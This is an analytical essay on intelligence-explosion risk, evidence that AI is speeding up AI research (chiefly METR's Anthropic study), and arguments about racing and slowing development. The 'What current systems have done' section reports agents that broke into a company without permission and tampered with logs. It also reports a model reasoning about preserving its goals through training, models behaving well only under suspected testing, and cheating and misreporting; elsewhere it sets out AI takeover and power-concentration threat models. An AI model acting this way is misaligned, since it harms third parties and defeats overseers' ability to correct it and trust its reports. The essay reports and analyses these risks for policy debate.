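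Public resistance could stop the process early on, but if AI replaces both workers and soldiers, people will have less leverage by the time the danger is obvious. A strike works because employers need the strikers, and a revolution is easier when soldiers have relatives in the crowd. Jedlička's objection is therefore much stronger against a change that takes fifty years than against one that takes five.

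### What speed adds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. The first is that it would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than the ones that reduce them. AI capabilities could outrun safety research, a company's ability to think through its decisions, and the public's ability to understand what is happening.

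Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise warn that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. They add that the gap would vary between fields. In computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence, because both are largely digital. In biology, defence would probably fall behind, because a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine does not. The order of discoveries also matters, since models that are good at biology might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

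Ord's second reason is that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later systems. Suppose each new generation has a 2 percent chance of developing a serious fault that it would pass on to its successors. If people catch 90 percent of these faults, the chance that they miss at least one in 20 generations is about 4 percent. If they catch only half, it is about 18 percent. A fast takeoff leaves less time to check each generation, even if it may not involve more generations than a slow one. Chan and colleagues count this weakening of oversight as a separate route to disaster, and they note that people who stop doing AI research may also lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems.

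Larger jumps between models are also dangerous because people would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Suppose software efficiency triples every year and a company releases a new model every three months. Each model is about 1.3 times as efficient as the one before. If progress becomes ten times faster and the company keeps to its schedule, each model is almost 16 times as efficient as the one before. One release would contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace, roughly the time between GPT-4o and the models of late 2026. Releasing a model every nine days would keep the jumps small, but people would have only nine days to learn from each model.

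The same arithmetic applies to a company that is three months ahead of its closest rival. Its lead in efficiency would grow from 1.3-fold to almost 16-fold, even though it would still be only three months ahead. Ord's fourth reason is that a small lead in time could therefore decide who wins. A 16-fold advantage in efficiency would not necessarily mean a 16-fold advantage in power, and rivals might copy or steal the new methods. But such a lead would make the last step of the takeover argument much more plausible, because the leading AI would no longer face defenders nearly as capable as itself.

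### Power in a few human hands

The last route to harm that Chan and colleagues describe could occur even if the leading AI does exactly what its owners want. In it, an intelligence explosion destroys the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. Those checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else.

A country with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyber warfare. If its rivals expected this, they might threaten to attack first. Within a country, a small group with secret access to the best AI system could use it to persuade important officials or undermine institutions. Automating the government could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. An army of AI systems built to obey its commander would not refuse orders, as human soldiers sometimes do.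 During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Alignment would not prevent a would-be dictator from using AI to seize power, and could make it easier, because the dictator needs AI systems that follow orders. Some humans would still be shaping the future, so this would not be an AI takeover, but nearly everyone else would have lost the ability to do so. Remedies for the two risks can also conflict. Keeping the most capable systems with a few closely supervised companies may reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it also puts more power within reach of whoever controls or supervises those companies.

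The expectation of a takeoff could cause serious trouble by itself. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He calls the equivalent for AI a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people expecting advanced AI to arrive soon. A government that believed its rival was months from an intelligence explosion might act on that belief even if the explosion would have stalled.

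Chan and colleagues give several reasons why these harms might not happen:

- AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in general, giving society more time to respond.
- Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.
- AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions adapt.
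- New capabilities might spread quickly enough to prevent anyone from dominating, and some might help defenders more than attackers.

Each of these would reduce the danger, but some depend on luck or on what people choose to do. AI will speed up safety research only if companies use it for that and can check the results. Capabilities are less likely to spread if the leading company keeps its best system secret, which it might do if the system is worth more to it as a researcher than as a product. The first two are more reassuring because they could hold even if everyone behaved badly, but they protect less against cyberattacks, which need neither factories nor general superintelligence.

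### What current systems have done

In 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to work separately on computer security tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

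The incident fits several parts of the takeover argument. The agents attacked a real company without being asked to, gained access to more resources, and tried to hide what they had done. The incident also weakens the reassurance that Thorstad draws from GPT-4o's answer, because a model may be able to explain why breaking into a company's systems is wrong and still do it while working on a task. But the incident is not evidence that the agents wanted lasting power, and people found out about it.

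A system that tried to preserve its goals through training would be more worrying, because training is how developers correct mistakes. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. This makes MIRI's prediction that AI systems will resist changes to their goals look less speculative, although GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

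Tests also reveal less if a model can recognise them. MIRI gives the example that handing someone power in a board game, where they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. Suppose a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 950 of 1,000 tests. Only the other 50 could reveal the problem. Suspicion doesn't prove bad intentions, though, because a model that also suspects a test during real work might behave well there too.

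Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. They also note that the systems can't complete some tasks, so people still have to step in.

People can still switch these systems off, but the takeover argument is about systems they could no longer stop. Developers can also reduce some kinds of misbehaviour once they know about them. For example, Claude agents reduced ten known failures in small models. That is encouraging but offers little reassurance about misbehaviour nobody has thought to test for.

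MIRI expects misaligned systems to become better at deception as they become more capable. This could be true, but it makes MIRI's argument hard to test, because good results fit it as well as bad ones. Even so, Thorstad's optimism would look better founded if misbehaviour also fell in situations that models did not recognise as tests, and stayed low over several generations of more capable models. If incidents became rarer but more ambitious and harder to detect, that would support MIRI. A fast takeoff would leave little time to find out which was happening, because each new generation could arrive before people had learned much about the last.

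## Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its own use of AI was probably the main reason. This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. It doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating or settle at the faster pace.

### METR's study of Anthropic

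The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the study Dean Ball was responding to in his essay on iron. METR published it on November 5, 2026, after working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

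METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. After also considering interviews and confidential data, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

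The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold.

METR guesses that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration comes from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. METR is much less sure of this share than of the acceleration itself, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

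METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than total progress. For example, if growing compute accounted for half of the earlier progress and kept contributing the same amount each year, software's contribution would have to become 2.8 times as large for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

Employees reported far bigger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity differs from a company's rate of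 progress. Staff also told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, although there were signs that it would soon do more by itself.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. thezvi notes that the redacted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting what comes next.

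Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. This worry is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any detailed evidence of self-improvement.

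Outsiders therefore have to trust METR more than METR thinks is ideal. Even the researchers who saw the data were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast, but METR wrote its conclusions independently and obtained most of the data it asked for.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

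### Did AI cause the acceleration?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, suggests that reasoning training may explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the company used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning models. Hardly anyone credited AI agents with that speedup, because they were still poor at research. Anthropic may only have been getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

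This explanation fits the public data well. If AI-driven research had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect the leading companies to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each seems to have sped up only once. The explanation also fits METR's belief that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, though the evidence for that judgement isn't public.

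Part of the change may also have been a sudden jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph using only the largest type of Claude model available at each point in time. The data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI had helped researchers enough to explain the first Mythos model. Such a jump could come from a larger model or a better training method, and it might not happen again.

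Unreleased models strengthen the case for continued acceleration. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and their scores raised the estimated acceleration from the company's earlier figure of 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. With only the public models, it is easier to conclude that there was a single jump. Outside researchers can't test the models that provide the newest evidence about the pace of progress.

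### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures how much code people produce and not how useful the code is.

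Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small model's training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Engineers have already spent years optimising Anthropic's largest training runs, so these results don't imply that Claude could make those 52 times faster too.

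Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, and gave several Claude models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

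These results don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the company deliberately chose moments when the staff had done badly. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, though a Claude judge might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

Later data suggest that Claude was also doing more work by itself. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is compatible with what staff told METR if the 26 percent is mostly routine work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

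### Why output per engineer is not the pace of progress

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Newer models do speed programmers up. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says this kind of trial has become unreliable because some programmers refuse to take part or leave out some of their work, which probably hides part of the gain.

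Surveys inside Anthropic have further problems. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. The fourfold gain that staff reported with Mythos Preview came from a larger March poll of 130 research employees, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

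More output can also have little effect on progress. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes didn't bring the company's next model four years closer.

Code output is still some evidence of researchers' productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. However, doubling each researcher's productivity doesn't double progress, because research also needs compute.

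A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If a company divides its budget efficiently, then 1 percent more labour adds about a third of 1 percent to total research effort. Suppose this holds for large increases too, and compute stays fixed:

research effort = (researcher productivity)^(1/3)

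In this calculation, making researchers 4 times as productive multiplies research effort by about 1.6, and making them 12 times as productive multiplies it by about 2.3. So a company's staff could really be 12 times as productive while the company progresses only about twice as fast. The calculation doesn't confirm the 12-fold figure, and the gain would be smaller if researchers had to wait longer for experiments.

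### OpenAI's task results

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its AI systems perform on real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to argue that popular forecasts are far too optimistic. These forecasts often extrapolate from METR's measure of the longest task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. Chan and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Naam finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

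He is probably right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in one popular programming benchmark. But OpenAI's data could understate progress, because people tend to give a better assistant harder work. The success rate may then hardly change even if the agents are improving quickly.

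### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also reports how well the company's models predicted text they had not trained on, before post-training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 and GPT-4 scored 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those scores are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 and 2.5 equally likely tokens, respectively.

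Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This looks like a much larger change than Anthropic's doubling.

Much of the difference comes from slow progress in the earlier period. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI improved its models in that period mainly through post-training. A model that scored about 0.76 later produced major mathematical results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If scores had fallen steadily by only 0.04 a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have reached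 0.76 by late 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. It could then apply all those improvements at once and use compute that it had not yet put into pretraining. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It credits the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, though its latest models did benefit from AI's contributions to their design.

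The measurement may also be flawed. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. Older models also split text into tokens differently, which can affect a score averaged over tokens. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, but they only weakly support the claim that AI was the reason.

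### Diminishing returns

Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on how quickly good ideas run out. A fully automated loop speeds up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues list the 90 percent intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The central estimates are all above 1, so the evidence leans towards acceleration, but it is far from settled because two of the three intervals extend below 1.

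Averages of these estimates lie behind Chan and colleagues' result that progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year of progress at the 2026 pace would then take about five weeks. This requires several things to be true:

- AI does all of the research, with no people left to wait for.
- The first doubling of software efficiency takes about 4.5 months.
- A model that is twice as good adds as much as twice as many researchers.
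- Returns do not fall while efficiency rises roughly 360-fold.
- Compute, data and training time do not become bottlenecks.

The 1.5-year estimate also relies on an average λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel would more than double progress. This is surprising, because researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. With the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and almost four years if λ is 0.5. So even when r is above 1, progress can accelerate quite slowly at first.

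The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in each field, which may leave out contributors from neighbouring fields. Compute grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the gains they credit to research may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which would make r too low. The equations have also worked well only for technologies that improve by a few percent a year.

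### Compute for experiments

The sceptics' best argument is that AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. Suppose a company can afford 200 large experiments a year, and one in ten leads to a useful improvement. A million AI researchers could propose better experiments, but the company could still run only 200. Even if every experiment succeeded, progress would be at most ten times as fast, unless the researchers found bigger improvements or cheaper ways to test them.

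Better algorithms might not remove this limit. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can use the savings to train a better model. If useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of its best model, they grow too, and the company can still run only 200. Chan and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found a software intelligence explosion to be impossible when experiments have to grow in this way.

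AI systems that do research also use chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If that share was very small to begin with, experiments may have lost little compute. But another 100-fold increase would take up a large part of the total, unless the share started well below 0.01 percent.

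Historical data do not settle the question, because AI companies increased staff and compute at the same time. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well one can replace the other from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

Supporters of the explosion hypothesis reply that experiments don't have to grow with the best models. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI might make those predictions more accurate. AI might also find approaches that use less compute, or improvements that need no experiments at all, such as a faster but mathematically equivalent way to do a calculation. In the example above, making useful experiments a tenth of the size would allow 2,000 a year instead of 200.

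METR saw no sign that compute for experiments, algorithms or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. Even if METR is right, a bottleneck that doesn't matter when progress is twice as fast might matter a great deal when progress is ten times as fast. So if progress speeds up and then levels off, limited compute seems the most likely reason.

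### Data, difficult tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of new internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, training on solutions that a computer has checked can make up for the shortage. Much of AI research can also be checked automatically, since an AI system can change some code and measure whether training becomes more efficient. A shortage of data might therefore do little to slow recursive self-improvement, while holding back AI in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

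Naam found that real work is much messier than benchmarks, which suggests that some research tasks will take longer to automate. Reliability matters especially when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a project requires ten tasks in a row, and nobody corrects the AI's mistakes. An AI that succeeds at each task half of the time would finish about one project in 1,000. At 95 percent per task, it would finish about six in ten. People may therefore remain essential for a long time, until a fairly small further improvement in AI makes them unnecessary for many projects.

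The last few tasks that people still do might be the hardest. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. If people still have to work out what went wrong, faster AI work could make that harder. Theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues suggests that automation can still lead to an explosion if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

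Long training runs also limit the pace by delaying when an idea helps the next generation of AI researchers. Companies can start new runs before the old ones end, as Anthropic's three new models between July and October suggest. This gives them new models more often, but doesn't shorten the delay between an idea and a model that uses it. More efficient training could shorten it if the company accepts a smaller gain in capability instead of using the savings to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this delay would slow an intelligence explosion.

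### How to tell a doubling from an explosion

A doubling of pace could be either a one-time improvement or the start of an explosion. The measurements below would help distinguish the two, especially if companies reported how much compute they used.

| Measurement | If the pace settles at about double | If an explosion is beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from software alone, at a constant level of compute | Roughly the same each year | Larger each year |
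| Increase in research effort from each extra index point | Stays below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Rises above that level and stays there |
| Extra progress from more AI researchers with the same compute | Soon becomes small | Remains large |
| Share of important advances that AI makes without help | Levels off | Keeps rising towards 100 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the level in the second row at about 15 percent per point, but only the companies have the recent data on software efficiency needed to check it. The paper also asks companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. There is almost no public data on how much they spend running AI researchers.

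The most useful test would be an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams more AI researchers and others more compute for experiments, then compares how much each group improves training. If more AI researchers helped little without more compute, the sceptics would probably be right about the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a much cheaper version, in which managers estimate how much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

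Measuring the overall pace of progress might give a late warning of an explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast six months after full automation as at the start, and about 2.7 times as fast after a year. METR's interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, a nearly twofold range. A second study with the same uncertainty could easily miss the first six months of an explosion.

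## Whether development can be slowed: rivals, inevitability and speed limits

AI progress could speed up for six months before any measurement clearly showed it, so anyone who wants the option of slowing it down has to prepare early. Many people who accept that a fast takeoff would be dangerous think such preparation is pointless, because they expect that if one company or country slows down, a less careful one will build the same systems anyway.

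### The argument from rivals

In the national version of this argument, AI will decide which country dominates the others. In President Trump's words, "whoever wins AI wins". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated AI research to compress years of progress into one and give the leading country overwhelming military superiority. He compared this advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had more advanced weapons and defeated Iraq's large army after 100 hours of ground fighting.

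Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, but a country two months ahead can't.

Companies reason in a similar way. Suppose that if the most careful company built superintelligence first, it would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its closest rival would have a 20 percent chance. If the careful company stops, the risk doubles. The argument fails if competition makes the careful company hurry so much that its own risk rises above 20 percent.

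Every company can also easily believe that it is the careful one. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with advanced AI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety. Each company set out to be more careful than the leader, but also added another competitor to the race.

Even companies that want to be careful find it hard to hold back alone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are under control, regardless of what others do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman report that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety. They say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive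 disadvantage, and that they didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

### When racing stops being the best choice

A simple game shows when this reasoning holds. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or to pace themselves. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total. If both move at the same speed, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and its probability is zero if both pace themselves, 10 percent if one races, and 20 percent if both race. The table shows the expected payoffs, with A's first.

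| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| A races | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. A gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever B does: 72 instead of 50 if B holds back, and 40 instead of 18 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 40, although each would get 50 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

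Now suppose the risk is 40 percent if one developer races and 60 percent if both do.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
| A races | 48, 12 | 20, 20 |

A should now hold back if it expects B to hold back, because 50 is better than 48, but it should still race if it expects B to race, because 20 is better than 12. The outcome therefore depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

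With these payoffs, racing against a developer who holds back is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe it creates is below 37.5 percent. But in this model, a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. If each developer instead loses 100 in a catastrophe, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

A high risk doesn't always give a developer reason to hold back. If one racing developer is as dangerous as two, a developer can't reduce the danger by holding back while its rival races, so it should race however high the risk is. People who say that somebody will build the technology anyway are in effect assuming that one racing developer is as dangerous as two.

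Verification can make restraint the best choice even in the first table. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat early. If they do, the other developer starts racing too, and both get 40. Cheating is a bad bet when:

72 × (1 − d) + 40 × d < 50

This is true when d is above about 69 percent. If a cheat who is caught also loses 20, perhaps because governments cut off its supply of chips, inspectors only need to catch cheats about 42 percent of the time. A higher shared risk also lowers the detection rate needed. If the risk is 20 percent when one developer races and 40 percent when both do, catching cheats 41 percent of the time is enough without any penalty.

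To enforce an agreement to slow AI development, inspectors have to catch a side that cheats before that side gets far ahead. They have many chances if getting far ahead takes a year, but few if it takes six weeks. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce before AI does most AI research and shortens that time. Both sides also have to believe in the danger, because a government that thinks there is no risk compares only the benefits of racing and slowing down, and decides to race.

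### How much of its lead the United States could give up

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six or seven months, but estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't rely on American work. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, use methods that others have already proven, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies do.

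If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. The delay would give American companies time to test their models, though it would not slow their internal research.

Limits on American research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling adds a little over three months. On that estimate, halving the American companies' compute would shorten their lead from compute by about a quarter.

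A US ban on using AI for AI research would be riskier if China didn't adopt one too. If China then progressed twice as fast as the United States, it would close a seven-month gap in seven months. Chinese companies might not progress that fast, because they have fewer chips and weaker models, but according to ChinaTalk they are closest to the American frontier in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating research. If the United States paused alone, a pause of a few months would therefore be much less risky than an indefinite one.

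### Is the future of AI already written?

Some people think the outcome is fixed whatever any country does. Mechanize, the company Matthew Barnett co-founded, defends this view, known as technological determinism, in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. The essay compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. It points out that different people have often made the same invention at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same technologies. It concludes that AI will automate the whole economy, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

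Simultaneous invention is good evidence that progress rarely depends on one person. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But nobody was trying to stop both of them, so the example doesn't show what would have happened if the main governments had agreed to restrict telephones and controlled the supply of copper wire.

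Governments have restrained several powerful technologies. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles and to let each side inspect the other. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, which lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and cited agreements on such missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reports.

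Agreements without inspections have a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Human gene editing is a more encouraging case. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Determinists can answer that none of these technologies promised to make whole economies far richer. Countries have been much less willing to give up fossil fuels, and global emissions kept rising for decades after negotiations to limit them began. Countries did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but industry could switch to substitutes. AI looks more like fossil fuels, so a permanent worldwide ban would be very hard to sustain.

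Delaying AI by a year or two is a much more modest aim. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, which makes AI easier to control than most software. Better algorithms could weaken this control by reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Still, the historical record is compatible with a useful delay, even if Mechanize is right about where AI will eventually lead.

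### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people eventually signed. Fortune (2026) reports that it asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary. Not all the signatories agreed that it was already time to slow down. According to The Decoder, the letter's key point is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

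In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day. It has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three quarters came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the letter is much better evidence of opinion at those two companies than in the rest of the industry.

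### Amodei's plan

Amodei made his own proposal in September 2026. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

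His plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

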